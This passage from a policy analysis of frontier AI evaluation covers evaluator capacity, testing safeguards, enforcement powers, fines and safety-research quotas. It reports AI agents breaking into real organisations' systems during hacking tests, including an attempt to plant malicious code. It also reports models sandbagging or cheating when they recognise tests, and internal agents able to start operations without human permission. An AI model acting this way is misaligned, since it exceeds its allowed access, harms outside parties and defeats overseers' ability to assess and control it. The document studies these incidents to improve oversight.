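OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits it worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

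### Are there enough evaluators?

METR lists six assessments it did with developers between late October 2025 and late August 2026. It also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which makes seven in ten months. Three of the seven were reviews of all or part of an Anthropic risk report, which is far less work than auditing a company.

The best guide to what one organisation can do is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR began the pilot in February, examined the four companies' most capable internal models and published its findings in May. So it could assess four developers in about three months when all of them cooperated, though it looked only at the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes.

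Suppose a law covers five developers, and assume again that a year of an evaluator's time costs $500,000. If an evaluator's whole fee paid for staff, the cost estimates for levels 1 and 2 would imply roughly these numbers:

| What the law requires | Full-time evaluators needed |
|---|---|
| A level 2 audit of each developer every year, at $1 million each | 10 |
| A level 1 evaluation of four new models a year from each developer, at $450,000 each | 18 |
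| Six evaluators permanently inside each developer, as METR has at Anthropic | 30 |

METR and Apollo together had an estimated 36 to 70 staff at the start of 2026, and METR has hired more since. The yearly audits alone would take 14 to 28 per cent of them, which seems manageable. All three requirements together would take 58 people, which is more than the lower estimate and most of the higher one.

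The field employed perhaps a few hundred people, so a yearly audit of each large developer looks feasible now. Continuous assessment, which the FRONTIER Act would require for the very largest developers, looks feasible only if the field grows. The table probably understates the difficulty, because $1 million is the bottom of the range for level 2 and evaluators specialise in different risks.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for each part of an audit, and that extra training could prepare university researchers, including graduate students, for the work. Investors expect demand to grow. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities, raised $80 million in September 2025. But its experience in summer 2026 showed that a well-funded company with prominent clients can still test unsafely.

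### Tests that reached real organisations

Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular said the models had not broken out of a sealed test environment and that it had no issues left to fix.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. The earliest incident apparently went unnoticed for about three months, since Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world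 systems during testing* (2026) dates it to April.

Government evaluators have had the same problem. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across about a fifth of its runs.

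AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider these choices as models improved. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

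These incidents suggest some minimum standards for anyone who tests dangerous abilities:

- The developer and the evaluator should agree in writing who checks the test environment before each evaluation, and internet access should need a specific reason.
- Someone should watch the runs live and be able to stop them.
- Evaluators should confirm that a model can complete each task in the intended way. Faulty instructions made some of AISI's agents believe they couldn't, and the creators of OpenAI's test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method. METR and AISI both think that impossible tasks encourage models to cheat.
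- Evaluators should keep full records, search them for incidents, and promptly tell anyone whose systems a model has entered.

An accrediting body could inspect for all of these. It would also have to accept some loss of realism, because a model without internet access can't do everything a human attacker can. AISI hopes to limit that loss by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

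Compulsory testing could lead to more tests with the safeguards off, and so to more accidents, especially if new evaluators enter the field quickly. But developers already run such tests without any law requiring them, and the attack on Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own tests. A law could make testing safer by requiring precautions that developers and evaluators have so far chosen for themselves.

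### What a clean result can't show

A harmful behaviour may be too rare for an evaluator to see. In Anthropic's review, models broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator would have about a 4 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour in 1,000 runs, and would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance. The rate depended on a faulty test environment, so it could be much higher or lower elsewhere.

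A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. It might then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. It could instead act more recklessly than it would outside the test if it believes nothing is real. AISI can't yet be certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

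To deal with this, evaluators can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and, at higher assurance levels, study its inner workings. They can also rely less on tests. In its pilot, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and studied incidents from other settings, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. Studying such incidents depends on access to company records.

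Critics of mandatory evaluation worry most about false assurance, in which people become less careful because a model has passed. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of testing depends on how good the test is and what people do after a model passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous enough to cause a disaster, that extra safeguards would prevent half of the disasters, and that a developer that finds the danger always fixes it.

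| | Chance of disaster if the developer keeps the safeguards | Chance of disaster if it drops them after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10 per cent | Does not apply |
| Test that finds the danger 60 per cent of the time | 4 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Test that finds the danger 30 per cent of the time | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |

Even the weak test helps if the developer keeps its safeguards, but it leaves the public worse off than no test if the developer drops them because of a clean result. In this example, a test has to find the danger more than half the time to make up for losing those safeguards.

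This is a strong argument against letting a clean result release a developer from other duties or from liability, but a much weaker one against testing. Brundage and colleagues accept that a level 1 audit misses a lot and wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields, but they still consider it meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment. They want every report to state its assurance level and assumptions, and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. A regulator could also ban advertising an evaluation as proof that a model is safe.

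METR's pilot shows that a limited conclusion can be useful. METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It also warned that harder-to-stop operations would become much more plausible within months. A developer could learn from this that it needs to investigate actively, and that the reassuring part of the finding will soon be out of date.

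## What should follow when an evaluator finds a problem?

METR had no power to make the four companies in its pilot act on what it found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast.

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a simple trick gets a model to help with a biological weapon. A law could attach any of these consequences to the finding, roughly from weakest to strongest:

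1. The evaluator tells only the developer.
2. The developer or the evaluator publishes the finding, presumably without the trick itself.
3. The evaluator tells a regulator.
4. The developer has to repair the safeguards by a set date.
5. The developer pays a fine.
6. The government bars the developer from releasing or using the model.

The order is only rough, because an embarrassing publication could cost a company more than a small fine.

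The table places the main laws and proposals on this scale, including OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) goes through that blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Strongest consequence | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | A company's monitoring fails a check | A board committee deals with it | The developer | None |
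| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's findings before release | Publication of the findings and the developer's response | The developer | A deadline for CAISI, of unstated length |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Breach of the law, including of the developer's own framework | Fine | A court, if the attorney general sues | In Illinois, 30 days to publish the audit report |
| FRONTIER Act, regular assessments | A weakness that the licensed verifier (IVO) reports | Duty to answer in writing, with fines for not answering | The developer decides what to fix, unless later rules say otherwise | 14 days to answer |
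| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Bar on development, release or internal use | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of a listed catastrophe | Bar on release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | 72 hours for the evaluator's warning |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | European Commission | No fixed limit |

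The table leaves out the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's daily fines and California's proposed shutdown power, whose trigger legislators have yet to decide.

### Who has to warn the government

An Illinois auditor that finds an imminent danger must tell the developer but doesn't have to tell anyone else. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, and its whistleblower protections cover only certain employees, so an auditor that voluntarily went to the state might face a lawsuit. The developer must report critical safety incidents, but a weakness that nobody has exploited usually doesn't count as one.

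Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Commerce Secretary after concluding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill puts no such duty on the auditors who check large developers every year.

In Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour period starts only when the evaluator completes its assessment. If this is read literally, an evaluator that found a danger in the second week of an eight-week assessment could wait another six weeks before the period began. The FRONTIER Act starts the period when the IVO reaches its determination, which is better, but an IVO could still gain time by deciding slowly.

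The same bill has a stricter rule for developers, which must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. Legislators could apply that rule to evaluators too.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

Bullock criticised the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act because a developer could hire its auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the recommendations. The July bill partly addresses this. A very large developer must answer the IVO's report, and the IVO then judges the answer. The developer must send that judgment to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. Failing to answer could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

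But the developer could answer that it intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when a developer must correct a problem, yet the bill doesn't clearly make breaking those rules punishable by a fine. Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim strong powers from broad wording, so it would be safer to put the duty to fix problems, and the penalty for ignoring it, in the statute.

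The Gujarat trial supports Bogen's view that findings need consequences, because the plants that cut their pollution when audits became more accurate were mainly those the regulator might close.

Developers have fixed problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before launch, though no law required it. A finding alone is probably enough when the fix is easy and the company would be embarrassed not to make it. A legal duty matters more when the fix would delay a launch or make the product less useful.

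Among enacted laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to fix the problems evaluators find, because Article 55 requires them to reduce systemic risks as well as test for them. An American version could set a deadline for the developer either to make the fix the evaluator recommends or to persuade the regulator that a different one would work. It should allow the second option because evaluators can identify a problem correctly and still recommend the wrong fix.

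### What a $40 billion company would pay

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines in Illinois and New York of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million.

The US House text of the FRONTIER Act sets maximum penalties of $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anyone who wilfully defied such an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

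Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximums work out as follows:

| Violation | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.0025 per cent | 13 minutes |
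| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.0075 per cent | 39 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 60 days | $60 million | 0.15 per cent | 13 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.9 per cent | 3 days |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 60 days | $600 million | 1.5 per cent | 5 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3 per cent | 11 days |

In the earlier two-company example, each company gained $150 million by testing quickly. The Illinois fine couldn't deter quick testing even if the state caught every violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation would have to last more than 150 days before the fine exceeded the gain. The maximum European fine would exceed the gain on average if the Commission caught more than one violation in eight and imposed the full fine each time.

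Regulators often impose much less than the maximum, so these figures overstate the fines companies are likely to face under all the laws. The laws also punish different things. Illinois can fine a company for breaking the company's own framework, but not because its model is dangerous.

A flat cap also weighs most on the smallest companies it covers. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold, 80 times the share for the $40 billion company. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework proposed fines tied to global annual revenue that would rise with repeated violations. That seems a better deterrent. With a flat cap, the Illinois law will have to deter companies mostly through publicity and the chance that an audit report helps someone else's lawsuit.

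### If the government misses its deadline

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI didn't finish by a statutory deadline, for instance because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

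Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The main shortage is likely to be expert staff, whom companies can pay more. Khan suggests funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it is late.

Suppose the law allows 30 days for each evaluation, CAISI has two teams that each need the full 30 days, and five developers submit models on the same day.

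| Rule if CAISI is late | Models released without a finished evaluation | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | 3 | 30 days |
| One extension of 30 days | 1 | 60 days |
| No release until CAISI finishes | None | 90 days |

If CAISI tested the most worrying models first, the one left untested under the extension would probably be the least dangerous of the five. The extension therefore seems to provide most of the safety benefit with a moderate delay.

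Besides being costly, an open-ended wait could let officials who disliked a company hold back its model by never finishing the evaluation. A deadline prevents such a delay, which might leave the company with no decision to challenge in court.

Developers could exploit a deadline too. They could submit models when CAISI was overloaded, or answer its questions slowly and let the time run out. The clock should start only when the developer has handed over everything the evaluators need, and it should pause while they wait for the developer to answer questions.

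Automatic release is easier to defend if another official can still stop the model later. OpenAI's blueprint relies on disclosure beforehand and liability afterwards, and Khan points out that neither undoes a catastrophe.

### An agency's order or a judge's

The US government has already restricted access to two AI models without a law designed for the purpose. Its export-control order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic disabled both for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bullock objects that, whether or not officials were right about the danger, they improvised with powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

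The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model without asking a judge. The Secretary could issue a temporary order after only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there was no time.

If the Secretary served the order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on 11 March, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The temporary order would expire by 15 April. The Secretary could then replace it with a final order based on a written finding. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

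No court could review the temporary order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A court could then set the final order aside only if it was unlawful or unreasonable.

Anthropic's June framework called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company's later draft keeps that power but makes it harder to use because, according to Baker Botts, the department must persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. before it can stop a model.

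An agency can act faster than a judge, but a mistaken order could be very expensive. If one model earned half of the company's $40 billion annual revenue, a 45-day halt would cost about $2.5 billion. If a judge took two weeks to stop a dangerous model, and each week of use carried an expected $1 billion in damage to the public, waiting for the judge would cost $2 billion. Assuming judges made no mistakes, letting the agency act alone would be better if more than about 55 per cent of its orders were justified, but nobody knows what the percentage would be.

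Combining agency orders with court approval could avoid most of the drawbacks of each. The agency could stop a model for a week, but would need a judge's approval to extend the order. A mistaken order would then cost the company about $380 million.

Whoever makes the decision needs the power to restrict more than a model's release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a bar on releasing the model would not have stopped them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could cover development, internal use and modified versions of the model.

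### Would a veto make evaluators too cautious?

Khan accepts there is a good reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. An evaluator that vetoed a model earning $20 billion a year could cost the developer about $385 million a week. The developer would have a strong incentive to use lawyers and politicians to pressure the evaluator, which might start to demand near-certain proof before reporting anything serious. But if people blamed the evaluator for disasters and not for delays, it might instead block harmless models.

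The FRONTIER Act reduces this pressure by having the IVO report what it found and the Secretary decide whether to stop the model. The Act also gives the IVO a good reason to report weaknesses. If it verified a model with inadequate safeguards, it could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

The bill's rules on lawsuits could have the opposite effect. If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. But this immunity covers losses from catastrophes that occur, so it might not protect an IVO if a developer sued it over sales lost to a false alarm. Congress could fix this by also protecting an IVO's good-faith warnings.

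Separating the two roles also leaves the final decision with a politician. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement, and could favour one company or punish another. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, and to send every order to Congress within three days.

The bill has no similar check on a Secretary who ignores a warning. It sets no deadline for acting on an IVO's referral and doesn't require the Secretary to explain a refusal. It also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days and to send Congress any refusal, along with the evaluator's warning.

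## Could developers be required to contribute a fixed amount of safety research?

Detecting and fixing more of the problems in AI models depends on research, but none of the enacted laws sets a minimum amount of it. Several researchers have suggested amounts, mostly as requests to companies rather than as draft laws.

### The amounts people have proposed

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The request included governments from the start, as VentureBeat reported in October 2023. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and argued that most safety problems were unlikely to disappear as models became more capable.

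The paper defines this work broadly. It includes ways to catch false but convincing answers, understand a model's inner workings, test for dangerous abilities, defend against misuse of AI and reduce bias. A company could therefore count a good deal of evaluation, security and fairness work towards its third. Bengio and colleagues don't base the figure on an estimate of how much research the problems need, and they admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve them in time. They want laws on audits, incident reports and licences, but they ask companies and funders directly for the budget commitment, so a compulsory third would go further than their proposal.

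In a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) proposes delaying the requirement until models become more dangerous. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* calls for companies to devote 25 per cent of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

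The 25 per cent comes from nuclear plants, where ptd finds that safety accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of capital costs. For the threshold, ptd starts from an AI attack that did perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion in damage and assumes that danger doubles with every five points. A little over seven doublings, or 36 points, bring the damage to about $700 billion, ptd's figure for the worst nuclear disaster. ptd concedes that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because a plant's safety spending goes largely to equipment and procedures, which are closer to a developer's safeguards than to its research.

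AI safety researchers have also suggested requiring a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold to raise safety research to a set percentage of its research hours. They did not specify the percentage.

Others would limit capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. In an example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so a cap on capability research doesn't guarantee much more safety research. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research.

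### What happened to OpenAI's 20 per cent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI made a promise much like a compute quota. It announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years.

Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to that share. OpenAI reviewed the team's compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but lacked the compute for more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders had left, and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff.

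One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. If OpenAI's chips in July 2023 supplied 100 units of compute a year, the team would get 80 units in total under the first reading and only 20 under the second. Either amount would soon be a small share of the company's compute as the total grew. At a hypothetical rate of tripling every year, even the larger allocation, 20 units a year, would be 0.7 per cent of the total after three years.

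OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that the promise had always covered safety work across the company and that it was keeping that promise. The announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also called the new team its chief research bet, so refusing that team chips was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise. The four years end in July 2027, and 20 per cent of the 2023 compute may now be such a small share of OpenAI's total that the company could easily meet the literal promise.

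A statute worded like OpenAI's public promise of compute to its Superalignment team would be just as hard to enforce. Legislators would have to specify whether the percentage applies to current or past compute, how much is due each year, and who can spend it. Safety researchers would also need a right to the chips, because the Superalignment team still had to ask managers who could refuse.

### How much do developers spend now?

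No frontier developer seems to publish the share of its research budget that goes to safety, so outsiders can't tell which developers would already meet a quota. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, which probably raised its share.

Publication counts are a poor substitute for spending figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. But Anthropic may have started to publish more about its products without cutting its safety research, and the count gives a short post the same weight as a year's work by a large team.

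*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that each company regularly report how it divides its compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland wants the reports mainly as a step towards slowing AI development. They would also give legislators a starting point for a safety research quota, because legislators can currently only guess how much compute companies already devote to it.

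### Five per cent of the hours

Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 3.6 million hours in total. The table shows how many hours different quotas would require, and how quickly 30,000 AI agents running at once would log them.

| Quota | Hours a year | Full-time people | Time for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 36,000 | 20 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
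| 5 per cent | 180,000 | 100 | 6 hours |
| 25 per cent | 900,000 | 500 | 30 hours |
| One third | 1,200,000 | 667 | 40 hours |

A hundred full-time safety researchers would be a substantial team, four times the size of Superalignment when it closed. But if the law counted AI agents' hours, a developer with enough agents could meet the year's quota in a morning. Running that many is plausible, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

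*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday has as many hours as a person's, the developer in the example would log about 11.2 million agent-hours a year and could meet the 5 per cent quota with 1.6 per cent of them. The number of agent-hours is also a poor measure of the amount of research, because an agent might spend an hour repeating a failed experiment or finish in an hour what would take a person a week.

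Counting only people's hours would prevent this. But if agents did 3.1 days of work for each human day, 5 per cent of the human hours would be only 1.2 per cent of the combined hours. The developer could also give its safety staff few agents and everyone else plenty, much as OpenAI gave its Superalignment team people but not enough chips.

A better rule would set a minimum number of human hours and entitle safety researchers to at least as much compute per person as other researchers. In the example, 100 of the 2,000 researchers would get at least 5 per cent of the research compute, including whatever their agents used. This would work as long as people directed most of the research. If agents ran nearly all of it, a company might employ so few researchers that their hours were no longer a useful measure of its research, and the law would have to set the minimum in compute or money.

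### What would count as safety research?

Companies do a lot of safety work that isn't research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes isolated training environments and monitors that watch its models at work. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of those environments. This work is valuable, but a company that uses dangerous models has to do it anyway. If it counted towards a quota, the company could meet it without learning much that was new.

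The table applies a simple test, which is whether the work is likely to produce safety knowledge that others could use.

| Activity | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running monitors that watch AI agents | No | It protects the company's own systems |
| Studying what makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor | Yes | Other developers could use the findings |
| Having agents try to escape from a training environment | No | It is a routine test of one company's defences |
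| Developing a new way to detect a model that deliberately does badly on tests | Yes | Evaluators everywhere need one |
| Training a model to follow customers' instructions more reliably | Usually not | The company would do it to sell the product |

The distinction could decide whether a quota has any effect. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its compute use, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). If that applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take a sixth of its compute, more than three times what a 5 per cent quota would require.

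Whether a quota is based on all compute or only research compute matters almost as much. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for research with minimal effects on capabilities and 4 per cent for software that checks for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. Even if all the research with minimal effects on capabilities were safety research, the company would fail a 5 per cent quota based on all its compute. It would pass one based on research compute, because research uses 68 per cent of its compute, and 4 is about 6 per cent of 68. If the misuse software also counted as safety research, the company would pass the quota based on all compute, with 8 per cent.

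A law could require far less safety research than intended if it set the amount as a percentage of the compute used in the final training run instead of all research compute. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. If a final run took a tenth of a developer's research compute, 5 per cent of that run would be just 0.5 per cent of the developer's research compute.

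#### Checking the labels

Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every task their chips perform, including details such as who ran it, which model and data it used, and how long it took. AI software and human reviewers would classify the tasks. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen, and an outside auditor would verify the report.

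A sample of 30 would usually catch widespread relabelling. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute in this category, the chance of at least one appearing in the sample would be about 96 per cent. If they used a twentieth, it would be 79 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognize that the project was mislabelled. Dean and Larsen warn that staff may gradually become generous in their labelling without anyone intending to deceive.

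They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when a company tries to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of the company's compute, the method is too imprecise for a 5 per cent quota, because a company that reported 5 per cent might be doing no safety research. It would work much better for a quota of 25 per cent or a third. A small quota is easier to check if it is measured in staff hours rather than compute, since an auditor can interview a hundred people about what they do.

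A company could also inflate its reported safety share by hiding other work. If it reported 100 units of compute, with 5 for safety, but secretly used another 50 for other work, the true share would be 3.3 per cent rather than the reported 5. Lifland therefore wants auditors to check both how much compute a company has and how that compute is used.

### Would a quota add any research?

Additionality is the part of the required work that a company wouldn't have done without the law. Suppose five developers, each with 2,000 researchers, already devote 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 per cent of their research hours to safety. A 5 per cent quota would require the equivalent of 100 researchers at each company, or 500 in total. Two of the companies already exceed the quota, and the other three would need to add 80, 60 and 20 people. The quota would therefore add 160 people, about a third of the total required.

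The two leaders might even cut back if the law made 5 per cent look like enough. Legislators could instead require every company to increase its own share by five percentage points, but that would punish companies that started early and reward any that cut their safety research just before the law took effect.

A minimum would also protect safety research that companies already do. OpenAI dissolved a team that it had described as vital less than a year earlier, and no rule required it to replace the work. A company under pressure from competitors could keep its safety staff more easily if its rivals had to keep theirs. So a quota could be worth having even if it added little research in its first year, though its supporters shouldn't count all 500 people as new.

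A much higher quota would add more safety research but would be hard to meet quickly. A quota of a third of the hours at all five companies would require 3,333 people. Many would have to come from capability research, and some would at first have little idea how to do useful safety research. Companies that couldn't find enough good projects would have a strong reason to relabel other work as safety research. Legislators who wanted a third would do better to raise the quota over several years, as more people learned how to do the research.

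### Safety work that makes models more capable

A method that helps people check a model's answers can also help the company train a better model. Dean and Larsen therefore count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, a company couldn't use its quota to pay for its next product. But much of the research Bengio and colleagues want companies to fund, such as making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, might not count toward the quota.

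In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Among the rules Gan tested that keep the safety share constant, setting the share before anyone knows how well the safety research will work is only slightly worse than setting it afterwards, unless that research also advances capabilities. This suggests that uncertainty about the research is a weak reason to delay a quota, but that a definition of safety research loose enough to include capability work could undermine one.

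The source of the extra compute also matters in the model. Taking it from capability research delays more powerful systems, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better services, while taking it from customers doesn't change the pace of development. In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from customers and devoting more of it to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is lower to begin with. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they are a reason to think that a quota might help even without slowing AI down, and that a high share early on could be better than the same share every year.

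A certifier could handle mixed projects by asking whether the company would fund them anyway to improve its products. If it would, the law doesn't need to require them. If it wouldn't, the safety results may justify some benefit to capabilities. This test requires a judgement about motives, which companies would dispute, but it would exclude fewer useful projects than the strict rule.

### Who should do the research?

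A company can contribute by doing the research itself, lending people, paying money or giving outsiders access. The four designs have different weaknesses.

| Design | Can the company relabel other work? | Would the research be extra? | Could it help the company's products? | Are its secrets at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house research that an outside body certifies | Easily, unless the certifier looks closely | Only above what the company already does | Yes, since it proposes the projects | Little, though the certifier must see the work |
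| Staff hours lent to accredited bodies | Hardly, since the host sets the work | Mostly, unless the company shrinks its own team | Less, if the host chooses the questions | Yes, since staff carry knowledge both ways |
| Levy that an independent funder spends | No, since it only pays | Mostly, unless the company or other funders cut back | Only through published results | No |
| Model or compute access for outsiders | Hardly, since outsiders choose the work | Largely, where outsiders had no access before | Sometimes, if outsiders find better methods | Yes, especially with model weights |

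#### In-house research

Some questions can only be answered by studying the newest models, which company researchers can do without moving them. The certifier could approve a plan at the start of the year and then check a random sample of projects. If the 100 people in the example worked in teams of four, the certifier would have 25 projects to follow, which seems manageable. It should accept failed projects, because good research often fails, but not projects that nobody seriously tried to complete.

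Companies could keep the results to themselves, which would waste much of the benefit. The law could require them to publish findings or, where publication would be dangerous, share them with the regulator and other developers. A company may reasonably object that safety results sometimes reveal how it trains its models. The certifier could then allow a delay or a shorter version, but the work shouldn't count toward the requirement if nobody outside the company learns anything from it.

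#### Lent staff

If five developers each lent 100 people, they would supply 500, probably more than the field of dedicated safety evaluation employed at the start of 2026. Hosts might struggle to supervise so many. Developers would be tempted to lend the people they needed least, so hosts should be able to interview candidates and reject them.

Seconded staff would expect to return to their employers, so they would be a poor choice to evaluate those employers or their rivals. They could safely work on general problems, such as better tests or tools for examining a model's inner workings. Their contracts would have to protect trade secrets without stopping them from reporting a danger, and the host would need to keep its secret tests from them.

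#### A levy

At the earlier guess of $500,000 for a year of an evaluator's time, 100 people would cost $50 million a year. Five developers would together pay $250 million a year, almost 17 times CAISI's budget. Payments are much easier to verify than hours, and a developer can't inflate them by running agents. If an hour of an agent's time cost $5, another invented figure, 180,000 agent-hours would be worth only $900,000.

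The funder could still spend the money badly, and a levy wouldn't give researchers access that developers refuse to provide. A university team with a large grant but only a customer account couldn't study how a frontier model works inside. A levy would therefore be most useful if researchers also had a right of access to models, including those that companies use only internally.

#### Access

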